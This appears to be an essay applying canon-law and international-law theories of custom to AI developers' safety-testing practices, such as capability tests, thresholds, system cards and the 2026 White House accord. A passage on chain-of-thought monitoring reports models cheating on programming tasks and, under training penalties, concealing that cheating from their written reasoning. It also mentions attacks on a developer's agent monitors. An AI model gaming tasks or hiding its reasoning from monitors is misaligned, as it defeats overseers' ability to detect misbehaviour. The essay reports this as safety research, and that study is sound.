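Secular legal theorists reached similar positions without the theology. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that long use becomes law through "the will of the sovereign signified by his silence". The English jurist John Austin developed this into a general theory in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He defined law in the strict sense as the command of a sovereign, backed by the threat of a sanction. People first follow a custom of their own accord, and until the state adopts it, usually through a court, Austin classed it as "positive morality", a rule enforced only by other people's disapproval. Judges can turn a custom into law because the sovereign lets them. Since the sovereign could overrule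 their decisions but does not, those decisions count as its tacit commands.

Austin's conclusion resembles the encyclopedia's, but his follows from how he defines law. If law is whatever a sovereign commands, practice alone cannot make law. His account of custom does not explain why law should be defined that way. His theory also does not require the community to intend a practice to be binding. If a court adopted a practice that traders followed purely for convenience, that practice would become law under his theory.

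The German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny denied that law starts with a sovereign. In *Of the Vocation of Our Age for Legislation and Jurisprudence* (1814), he opposed a proposal for a single civil code for the German states. He argued that law grows out of a people's shared convictions, as their language does, and that jurists only later work it into a system. In his *System of the Modern Roman Law* (1840), he called custom a sign of law that already exists in the people. On this view, law comes from the people's shared conviction, and both the practice and the legislator's approval are evidence that this conviction already existed.

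This conviction is very hard to observe except through the practice. If parishes fast every year, an observer cannot easily tell whether they share a legal conviction or have inherited a habit. Canonists face the same problem with the intention to bind, but they can also look to the legislator's approval, a test that Savigny gave up. He also thought that in a developed society jurists continue making law as representatives of the people. That is plausible as history, but a conviction that only jurists hold hardly counts as the will of the people.

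Some canonists have borrowed his language. Larrainzar quotes the Italian canonist Vincenzo Del Giudice, who defined customary law as unwritten law that springs spontaneously from the "juridical sentiment" of a community. Larrainzar treats this definition and Maldonado's formula as one doctrine. The two are compatible as long as the community supplies the content of the rule and not its binding force.

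### Hart on silence

The best-known objection to tacit commands comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart imagines a sergeant who orders his men to do certain chores. If the general learns of the order, has time to consider it and chooses not to interfere, he can fairly be said to have tacitly ordered the chores himself. A modern legislature is seldom in that position with a custom that courts enforce. It may never have heard of the custom, so its failure to interfere need not express any will. Seven centuries earlier, Bartholomew of Brescia had also noticed that rulers may not know of a custom, but he concluded that a custom should not need the ruler's knowledge in order to bind.

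Within canon law, the objection is strongest against approval inferred from silence alone. It applies to Aquinas's toleration and to the Eastern code's tacit consent, unless there is evidence that the legislator knew of the custom. It does not affect express approval of a custom, and it does not defeat the doctrine of connivance, which already requires knowledge.

The objection does not apply to standing approval, because the legislator has published his consent in a general rule and nobody has to infer it from his silence. He doesn't need to know of each custom, just as a parliament that taxes incomes doesn't need to know what each person earns. Hart did not object to this kind of arrangement. He argued that a statute is law before any court applies it, and that a custom could also be law before then if the legal system accepts a rule that recognises customs of that kind. The canon that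 gives force to a custom after thirty years is such a rule.

But standing approval makes it harder to attribute a custom entirely to the legislator's will. Suppose a custom meets all the conditions, but the pope never hears of it and might have condemned it if he had. He has still "approved" it, in the sense that his rule covers it, although only its followers ever considered that particular practice. This is closer to delegation than to consent in the ordinary sense. The Catholic Encyclopedia could correctly reply that a delegate's authority still comes from the person who delegated it. The legislator then authorises a custom whose content the community has decided.

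### Canonists who would give the community more

The current Code requires a community to act with the intention of introducing a law, which strengthens the community's side of the argument. The requirement would be strange if the community supplied only the raw material for the law. Larrainzar reports that Feliciani called for deeper study of how canon law might give custom greater weight, covering both the theory and the practical consequences. Much later, Feliciani came to doubt that many communities could form the intention the Code requires.

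Onclin allowed the community a larger possible role than his remark about "occasion" suggests. The law of his day reserved governing power to clerics, so the faithful could have no share in legislating. He thought the Church could change that rule and let the community take part in legislating, though always under the hierarchy. The encyclopedia had denied the faithful legislative power on two grounds, divine right and canonical statute. If Onclin is right, divine right prevents the faithful only from legislating independently of their pastors, and the Church could change the statute that keeps them from legislating with their pastors.

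The American canonist James Coriden returned to the half of Gratian's sentence that the Code omits. In *The Canonical Doctrine of Reception* (1990), he argued that a law cannot guide a community effectively unless the community accepts it. Hardly anyone would deny this if "effectively" means that people actually follow the law. The stronger claim, that a law does not bind a community that has not accepted it, is controversial because under the Code a law comes into existence when the legislator promulgates it. Defenders of the stronger claim must either reconcile it with that rule or ask the legislator to change the rule.

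## The testing practices AI developers share

Canonists disagree about how much a community contributes to a custom, but they agree that there has to be a practice first. They require that the acts be free, uniform, frequent and public, and that the greater part of the community perform them. These conditions need some adapting to fit companies. A developer acts freely if no law or official compels it, since, as Suárez held, merely obeying a law does not create a new one. Its conduct counts as uniform if other developers do roughly the same thing, frequent if it does so at nearly every major release, and public if outsiders can see it.

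### Which companies make up the community

Nobody has settled who belongs to the community of frontier developers, so it is hard to say what most of its members do. In December 2025, METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The list includes no Chinese companies and omits France's Mistral.

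A different set appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's reviewers failed xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek, and gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the index grades nine companies on governance and transparency as well as technical risk assessment. A low grade therefore doesn't show that a company skips any particular test.

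Frameworks show what companies promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined what companies do by scoring the sixteen that had signed eight commitments to the White House, fifteen companies in 2023 and Apple in 2024. They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point for an indicator if its public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed it had done what the indicator describes.

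The average score was 54%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. On six of the eight commitments at least one company earned full marks, and on five at least one earned nothing. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't disclose it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, and they have good reasons not to reveal how they guard model weights. The scores therefore probably understate compliance. They suit the canon-law question better, because a practice has to be public to count toward a custom.

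The six highest scores went to the six companies that then made up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Some of the other signatories largely do not develop models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so they had less to test. The Forum's members come closest to being a community with shared habits. But xAI and DeepSeek also build advanced models, so a custom that left them out would have large gaps.

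### Dangerous-capability tests before release

Most developers that publish a framework say they test for dangerous abilities before release. In an early written promise, seven companies told the White House in July 2023 that their own staff and outsiders would test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

That promise covered only models more powerful than any the industry had yet released, so a company behind the leaders could have launched many models without testing any and still kept its word. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which covers far more releases.

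In their frameworks, the companies agree fairly well on what to test for. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere, which concentrates on matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs. The companies agree less on newer dangers. Six cover the automation of AI research, and only Google DeepMind and Nvidia list the manipulation of people. Nine of the twelve say when or how often they will test, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Magic promised in its policy to develop detailed tests later, before deploying frontier coding models.

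Developers' testing methods vary more than the subjects they test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report based mainly on its members' practice, describes three common approaches. In a relative assessment, the developer compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model it has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology, the developer may stop there. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and the developer checks whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, the developer has novices work through a long stretch of a mock attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model helps.

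These approaches differ greatly in cost and in the strength of their evidence. The Forum suggests that a developer can move from the cheap comparison to the expensive simulation as a model gets closer to danger, though it adds that real assessments are often less orderly. It also says that any method that rigorously connects evidence to conclusions about safety may be just as valid. That is sensible advice in a young science, but it means developers can test for the same danger without a uniform method. Two companies can both say they have tested for biological danger when one has run a set of questions and the other has spent weeks with volunteers.

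### Testing against thresholds

A threshold is the level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that a model needs stronger protections. The practice of setting thresholds goes back to the first framework, in September 2023. METR found them in nine of the twelve frameworks, including those of all six Forum members. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none.

Each company sets its own thresholds, and they measure different things. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale from attackers with low to medium resources, compared with a baseline without generative AI. A model that helped novices with steps that were never the main obstacle could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's. Microsoft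 prefers to define thresholds in words because this is more flexible, while xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. The introduction to xAI's framework refers to thresholds that the company "may utilize", which does not commit it to using them.

The thresholds also change, and all twelve companies provide for revising their frameworks. In the version METR compared, Anthropic's higher threshold for these weapons covered models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By the time of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was asking whether a model could substitute for the rare experts who can develop a new weapon. The later wording may well be better, but a practice that keeps changing is harder to treat as a single practice.

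Developers have become less settled on what to do after a model crosses a threshold. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that these four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. If the reviewers are right, half of the eight developers have loosened this part of their frameworks. The testing practice survives, since the companies still measure their models against thresholds, but crossing one now commits them to less.

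Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large developers now act at least partly because a statute requires it, so what developers did before the law is better evidence of a custom than what they have done since.

### System cards

The 2023 White House commitments also asked companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, and safety evaluation results. Companies usually do this in a system card. Leading developers still publish cards with major models, but the contents vary a good deal.

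OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), dated 5 March, opens with tests of everyday safety: whether the model refuses forbidden requests, resists attempts to trick it, handles health questions properly and avoids deleting a user's data by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than ninety pages, most of them organised around misuse and loss of control. Google assesses the model against its own thresholds in each area. Both documents serve as system cards, but the two models' results would be hard to compare.

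Developers also publish cards late. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that one AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". The campaign group PauseAI, in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, accused the company of breaking the pledges it had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, though PauseAI wants to halt frontier development and is not a neutral judge. A late card can show what the company tested, but outsiders see it too late to object before the public has the model.

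The habit is weak beyond the big developers. A survey of 30 AI agents, products that carry out tasks in a browser or other software, found that developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no third-party testing data for 23. An agent's maker may be relying on the system card for the underlying model, so frontier developers haven't necessarily stopped publishing. But the practice hasn't spread to the products that many people use.

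### Access for outside evaluators

Several developers let outsiders test models before release, but they differ in what they allow. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in risk assessment pilots, and says they have also given it access to models. Google's Gemini 4 report has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. OpenAI leads on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, partly because it works with a diverse range of external testers.

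Some of what is called outside testing doesn't involve access to an unreleased model. In March 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. That month it also described how one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider who finds weaknesses in a company's monitoring may do more good than one who repeats the company's own benchmarks. But reviewing a report, attacking a monitoring system and testing a model before launch are different acts, so they can't be counted together as instances of one custom. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 raised the same problem, because METR had tested the model and Britain's institute had not.

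It is also unclear whether developers follow these practices freely. The US government asked for time to assess GPT-5.6's capabilities, so OpenAI first offered the model only to "trusted partners" before launching it to the public on 9 July 2026. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier government directive to Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A company may grant such a request willingly, or because it expects an order if it refuses. A canonist would count the resulting test towards a custom only if the company was willing. Companies had given outsiders access for years before these interventions, so the practice was freer when it began than it is now.

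### Testing models without their safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters as well. A model that refuses every question about pathogens will score badly on a test of biological knowledge, even if it could answer correctly. Anyone who got past the refusals would then have a more capable assistant than the score suggested. To avoid underestimating a model's abilities, a developer can test a version without the safeguards.

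METR notes that OpenAI reported that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum describes checking whether a model scored low because it lacked the ability, refused or deliberately underperformed. It also describes assessing risk before mitigation, and says that some frameworks call for a second assessment once safeguards are in place.

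METR does not count this practice separately. The closest item in its comparison is a stated intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during evaluations, which it found in seven of the twelve frameworks. The seven belong to the Forum's six members and G42, an Emirati company. That is a bare majority of the companies METR compared but all of the Forum's members, so how widely the intention is shared depends heavily on which companies count as the community. The item is an imperfect substitute for the practice, because a developer can try to bring out a model's abilities through better prompts and tools while leaving its refusals in place.

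### Leaving a model's written reasoning alone

Many current models write out their reasoning, usually called a "chain of thought" (CoT), before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI used one model to read another's reasoning and catch it cheating on programming tasks. This can work far better than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. Even a weaker model could monitor a stronger one.

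The practice is to avoid penalizing a model during training for what it writes in its chain of thought. A model penalized for writing that it plans to cheat may stop cheating, or may just stop writing about it. The penalty is still tempting because OpenAI research found that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the training reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents, as long as the pressure is light.

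OpenAI has reaffirmed its commitment not to put direct pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Google follows the practice too, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) illustrates the reason for it with a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning.

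*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, language associated with cheating fell by 61% in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating rose by 26% in its solutions. The model left 11.2% of its cheats unmentioned at the start and 36.4% by the end. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have thought that cheating had more than halved, when it had grown by about a quarter. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model kept mentioning its cheats at roughly the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any product.

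Anthropic's lapses involved models that it released. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes them in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the training reward in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, much smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. The earlier Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because Anthropic had no clear policy on whether to avoid it. Redwood guesses that a process to catch most such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It also credits Anthropic with disclosing the problem, and OpenAI with apparently avoiding it.

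An accidental breach is weaker evidence against a custom than a decision to abandon it. Aquinas thought repeated acts could make law because they seem to come from a deliberate judgment, and nobody at Google judged that this penalty was a good idea. Opus 4 is different, because a company that hasn't decided whether to follow a practice isn't following it, even if some of its training runs happen to comply.

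The larger problem is publicity, because a developer follows this practice by not doing something in a training process that outsiders never see. If Google and Anthropic had not disclosed their lapses, an observer would have had little chance of telling their conduct from perfect compliance.

### The practices against the canonists' conditions

The table rates each practice on its record up to late 2026. Where there is a count, "greater part" refers to METR's twelve companies; otherwise, it refers to the developers known to follow the practice.

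| Practice | Free | Uniform | Frequent | Public | Greater part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests before release | Mostly | In subject, not method | Yes, among leading developers | Yes, through system cards | Yes; 11 of 12 cover biological or chemical weapons | Passes in a broad form |
| Testing against thresholds | Yes at first; California now requires frameworks | In structure, not content | Probably; 9 of 12 set a schedule for tests | Yes | 9 of 12 | Passes in a broad form |
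| Publishing a system card | Mostly | No, in content or timing | Yes, among leading developers | Yes, sometimes late | Leading developers; not shown for the rest | Borderline |
| Pre-release access for outside evaluators | Doubtful since mid-2026 | No | Often | Partly | At least five have worked with METR | Fails |
| Testing without safeguards | Yes | Not known | Not known | Seldom | 7 of 12 promise something close | Not proved |
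| Not penalising written reasoning | Yes | No, given Anthropic's record | Outsiders cannot tell | Only through disclosure | Not shown | Fails |

Two practices are common enough to count as shared, but only if they are described loosely. Before release, most frontier developers test whether a new model could help with biological weapons, and most compare the results with thresholds they set themselves. Publishing system cards would also count if any card, at any time, were enough, but a rule that let a card appear weeks after the model would be of limited use. Giving outside evaluators access does not count, mainly because developers give different evaluators different kinds of access. Testing models without their safeguards might count if more companies documented it.

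A regulator that endorsed the two practices that pass would bind developers to very little. A company could use one set of automated questions to meet a duty to test for biological danger, and could meet a duty to apply thresholds by setting them high. The regulator could ask for more, such as a trial with human novices for every model near a threshold, but fewer companies do that at every release, so the regulator would be writing a new rule rather than approving a custom.

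## Whether developers regard their testing practices as obligatory

A company can run the same test before every release for years without thinking it has to. A canonist would not call this a custom, because the community must also follow the practice as an obligation. International law requires the same of states and calls it *opinio juris*, a sense of legal duty. International courts have had to decide what counts as evidence of that sense of duty, and their decisions are useful here because AI developers, like states, are rivals who write a great deal about their intentions.

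### Acting from a sense of legal duty

The Statute of the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, describes international custom as "a general practice accepted as law". The court explained what "accepted as law" means in the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany along a line equally distant from the coasts, and pointed to about fifteen cases in which other states had used such a line. The court found no evidence that those states had felt legally obliged to use it. It observed that states perform many acts of ceremony almost without exception, but only from courtesy, convenience or tradition.

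Refraining from an act also creates a custom only if it comes from a sense of duty. In the *Lotus* case (1927), France argued before the Permanent Court of International Justice that states rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas. The court replied that this would show a custom only if the states had felt a duty not to prosecute. By that standard, developers who avoid penalising a model's written reasoning create no custom if their only reason is that the reasoning is useful to monitor.

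The requirement is puzzling because a practice becomes law only once people follow it in the belief that the law requires it, and until then the belief is false. Canon law has the same difficulty if, as Bunge holds, people have the intention to bind when they follow a practice because they believe they have to.

One answer is that the first people to follow a custom wrongly believe it binds them, and their belief later becomes true. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen objected in 1939 that the doctrine, read literally, requires states to be in error. That would be an odd way to make law, since an honest lawyer could stop a custom from forming by telling people they had no duty to follow it. Savigny's theory avoids the puzzle but relies on a shared conviction that is hard to observe. Others suggest that a practice starts as a convenience and the sense of duty grows later, as people come to rely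 on it. This often describes accurately how a custom developed, but the first person to feel legally bound is still wrong.

The legal philosopher John Finnis gave a better answer in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). On his account, the people who start a custom judge that a common rule on the matter would be good, and that their practice would be a suitable rule if others generally adopted it. They need not believe that a rule already exists, since both judgments can be true before there is any law. The wording of canon 25 fits this account well, because a community that intends to *introduce* a law cannot think that the law already exists.

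The choice between these answers matters for AI. If developers must believe that the law already requires their tests, the question is hardly worth asking, because until recently no statute required them. Under Finnis's version, a developer must regard the practice as one it is not free to drop and think that every developer should be under the same rule. That is a fairer standard, and what companies have written gives some evidence on both points.

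### What companies undertook at Seoul

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, lists the "voluntary commitments" that sixteen companies accepted at the summit in May 2024. The word "voluntary" describes how the companies took on the commitments, and does not show whether they meant to be bound. People voluntarily take on binding commitments when they sign a lease or take a religious vow. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself legally just by announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

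Some of the Seoul commitments use strong language. The companies agreed to assess the risks of their models before deploying them and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

The terms on outside testing are much weaker. Risk assessments "should" consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the possible evaluators include independent testers, the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, and other bodies which that government considers appropriate. Anthropic has its headquarters in the United States, so its decision to bypass Britain's AI Security Institute with Mythos 5.1 was consistent with the Seoul text. The White House's later request that US officials test first also appears consistent with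 it. Any obligation for developers to give the institute access would have to come from another source.

Because the science is still developing, the companies also agreed that their approaches to all of the commitments "may evolve", provided that they publish updates with their reasons. A company can therefore loosen its tests, but it has to do so publicly. This duty to explain is small, but the companies accepted it knowing that no authority would enforce it.

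### The White House accord and its deadlines

President Trump and six executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed the accord of 29 September 2026. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), an Indian news agency's report, quotes much of it. Each company promised four layers of control. It would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator would provide a third layer, and an independent committee of the company's board would receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

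The closing passage is the best evidence so far that developers intend to bind themselves. The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and declared that their companies were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required". The passage is not evidence of obligation in the *North Sea* sense, because the companies plainly did not think that any law required the controls. It comes quite close to obligation in Finnis's sense, because the companies accepted a standing obligation that did not depend on a statute and could imagine the same obligation as law for everyone.

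However, "may make sense" is a lukewarm request for a law. Trump, who signed the accord alongside the companies, continues to oppose federal legislation, and Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for it. A company might therefore have signed partly to prevent a law, which is nearly the opposite of intending to introduce one.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Canon 25 requires an intention to make law, which is more specific than a moral commitment. Parishioners who say the rosary together every evening out of devotion may feel that it would be wrong to stop, but they do not mean to make it unlawful for anyone to stay at home. The administration announced no means of enforcement, and Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

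People who intend to bind themselves usually specify what they must do. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who may carry out the independent assessments or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and one of them could hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but she describes the gap correctly.

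On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force added dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) carries a Reuters report that quotes the White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the signatories "committed to" having minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date they "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, so a company whose committee doesn't meet by then has broken no promise. Stan also points out that the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

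LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding, but the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote of official deadlines for a "nonbinding accord". Semafor's description seems more accurate, since LaCasse also reports that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

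Whatever its weaknesses, the accord recorded the companies' intention before most of the practice began. Custom usually develops in the opposite order, as when parishioners fast for years and an observer then has to guess what they had in mind. If all six signatories hire auditors this month and keep using them at each major release, a regulator looking back from 2029 would have much better evidence of intention than canonists normally get, but for only part of the community. Six of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared have signed, and Microsoft and Amazon are among those that have not.

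### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are much weaker evidence. They grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles III hosted in Scotland in September. The principles are meant to set out values and limits against which people can judge their choices. Their aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), an announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the later talks.

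Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, which include "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and a call for AI that is "safe, honest, and transparent by design". None of the headings mentions testing, no penalties apply and no organisation checks whether companies comply. It isn't clear that companies have signed. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but the foundation refers only to participants from those companies who contributed to the principles. A company that helps to draft a statement of values shows that it wants to be associated with them, but it doesn't thereby accept an obligation to run any particular test.

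### Commitments that depend on rivals

Several of the leading developers made their safety frameworks conditional on what their competitors do, even though each company writes its own and can make it as firm as it likes. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy at that time had a similar provision in a footnote, under which the company would also press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

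Clauses that let a company relax its commitments when its rivals do mostly concern the protections that follow a dangerous test result, so a company could rely on one and keep testing as before. Still, these clauses affect how seriously anyone can take the company's framework as an obligation. The obvious reading is that a company that reserves this right was never really bound.

A developer may regard testing as obligatory even if its policy makes testing conditional on what competitors do, because many real obligations depend on reciprocity. Treaties are binding, for example, even though a state may suspend one when another party seriously breaks it. Such a developer may be willing to accept a rule as long as it also covers competitors. Anthropic came close to saying this in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of others from what it thought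 the whole industry should do. In canon law, the intention to introduce a rule belongs to the community, not to each member. If most developers hold the view "we will if everyone must", the community arguably intends a rule for all of them, even though no developer intends to bind only itself.

The more damaging evidence is that companies have gone back on promises, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found with commitments to pause. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, a February 2025 post by Wildeford, describes an older example from outside testing, in which Google gave up its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Wildeford allows that the change may have been merited, but he objects that companies can withdraw from such commitments at any time, for any reason, and may face no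 consequences.

A company's reasons for departing from a practice can show whether it regards the practice as obligatory. In the *Nicaragua* case (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state which breaks a rule but defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule confirms the rule. Google did not confirm its pledge in this way in 2025, because it cited competition, which is a reason for having no such pledge at all. By contrast, Google and Anthropic both disclosed lapses from the habit of not penalising a model's written reasoning, and described them as accidents. People apologise for an accident only if they accept that they should have acted differently. This habit therefore meets the test of intention better than most of the others, although it fails the canonists' conditions for a practice.

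International lawyers also look for protests from those affected by a breach. After Anthropic bypassed the British institute, the critics quoted at the time were a former OpenAI researcher and a campaigner for creators' rights. If a rival developer had complained that it had submitted its own model and expected Anthropic to do the same, that would have been stronger evidence that developers regard the practice as an obligation they owe one another.

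Some developers, however, support binding rules. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legislation that would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory for frontier developers, and members of Congress have introduced bills with similar aims. Also in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that no one pass a limit before proving that their safeguards are adequate. On Finnis's account, a company that tests its models and publicly asks for a law requiring all developers to do the same comes close to having the intention to bind. Its appeal also resembles the tacit request to the legislator that Bunge finds in every custom, though the company's request is explicit.

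A company might want a law that requires testing without feeling any obligation to test, because large companies can gain from rules that smaller ones struggle to afford. Desai warns that an expensive assurance process could shut small developers out. Support for such a law is also uneven. Anthropic has asked for mandatory testing in some detail, while others have gone no further than the accord's remark about codifying its steps some day. At most, a few developers have the intention that canon law requires. The rest, who make up the greater part of the community, have shown only that they might accept an obligation if their rivals had to accept it too.

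### Why a company might stop volunteering

Suppose a regulator could turn a testing habit into a duty by endorsing it, but only if developers had followed the habit intending it to bind them. A developer's easiest defence would be to deny that intention, for example by adding a sentence to every system card stating that it ran the tests voluntarily and recognised no obligation to repeat them. States routinely make similar disclaimers. After the US Navy shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States paid compensation to the victims' families *ex gratia* (as a favour), so that the payment would not count as an admission of liability.

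A state can usually escape a custom of international law by objecting persistently while the custom is forming. Under canon law, however, the intention of most of the community is enough on the usual view, so a lone company's disclaimer of obligation would not protect it. But if every company's lawyers recommended the same disclaimer, the written evidence would no longer show any intention to be bound, and a regulator would have to try to infer it from conduct.

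A company could also stop running the tests. An invented example shows when this would make sense. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to volunteer for an outside test before releasing a model. Testing lowers a company's result by 3 through delay and staff time. Each company's test raises both companies' results by 2, because it reduces the chance of an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry. A company that volunteers also gains 2 in goodwill. If endorsement makes the test compulsory, each company the duty covers loses a further 2 because it can no longer skip the test when a launch is urgent. The table gives A's result first and B's second. If only B volunteers, the results are the same with the companies swapped.

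| | No endorsement | Endorsement binds only volunteers | Endorsement binds both companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both volunteer | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only A volunteers | 1, 2 | −1, 2 | 1, −1 |
| Neither volunteers | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without endorsement, each company does better by volunteering, whether or not the other does. If B volunteers, A gets 3 if it does too and 2 if it doesn't. If B doesn't volunteer, A gets 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The payoffs are roughly like this when goodwill is valuable and a company can stop volunteering whenever it likes.

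The middle column shows the chilling effect. The volunteer now takes on a lasting duty that its rival escapes, so each company does better by staying out, and both get 0 when they could have had 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. In the example, the regulator's attempt to help creates the dilemma, but Wildeford thinks AI companies are already in one, because a developer that cuts corners on safety can move faster and take customers from those that don't.

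Extending the duty to the rival removes the problem. In the last column, a company that stays out while the other volunteers has to test anyway and earns no goodwill, so it gets −1 instead of the 1 it would have got by volunteering. Volunteering is again the better choice in every case. But both companies get 1 under the endorsed rule and would have had 3 if the regulator had left the habit alone, so a company that trusted the habit to last would still oppose endorsement. A company that expected goodwill to fade and its rival to stop testing might reasonably support it, provided the duty did not take away too much flexibility. In this example, a duty whose lost flexibility lowered a company's payoff by less than 1 would not deter anyone, even if it covered only volunteers.

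Canon law also requires the greater part of the community to follow a practice before it can become a custom, and with two companies that means both. The regulator could then endorse the test only if both volunteered. If B volunteers, A now gets 2 by staying out, because no duty can form, and only 1 by joining in. So one company tests, the other benefits, and no custom forms. In a larger group this matters only to a company whose participation would create a majority, such as the seventh of twelve, but frontier developers are few enough for a company to know when it is in that position. A regulator would avoid the problem the first time if it assessed the practice as it stood before the regulator announced its plans. After that, companies would know that volunteering could lead to a binding duty.

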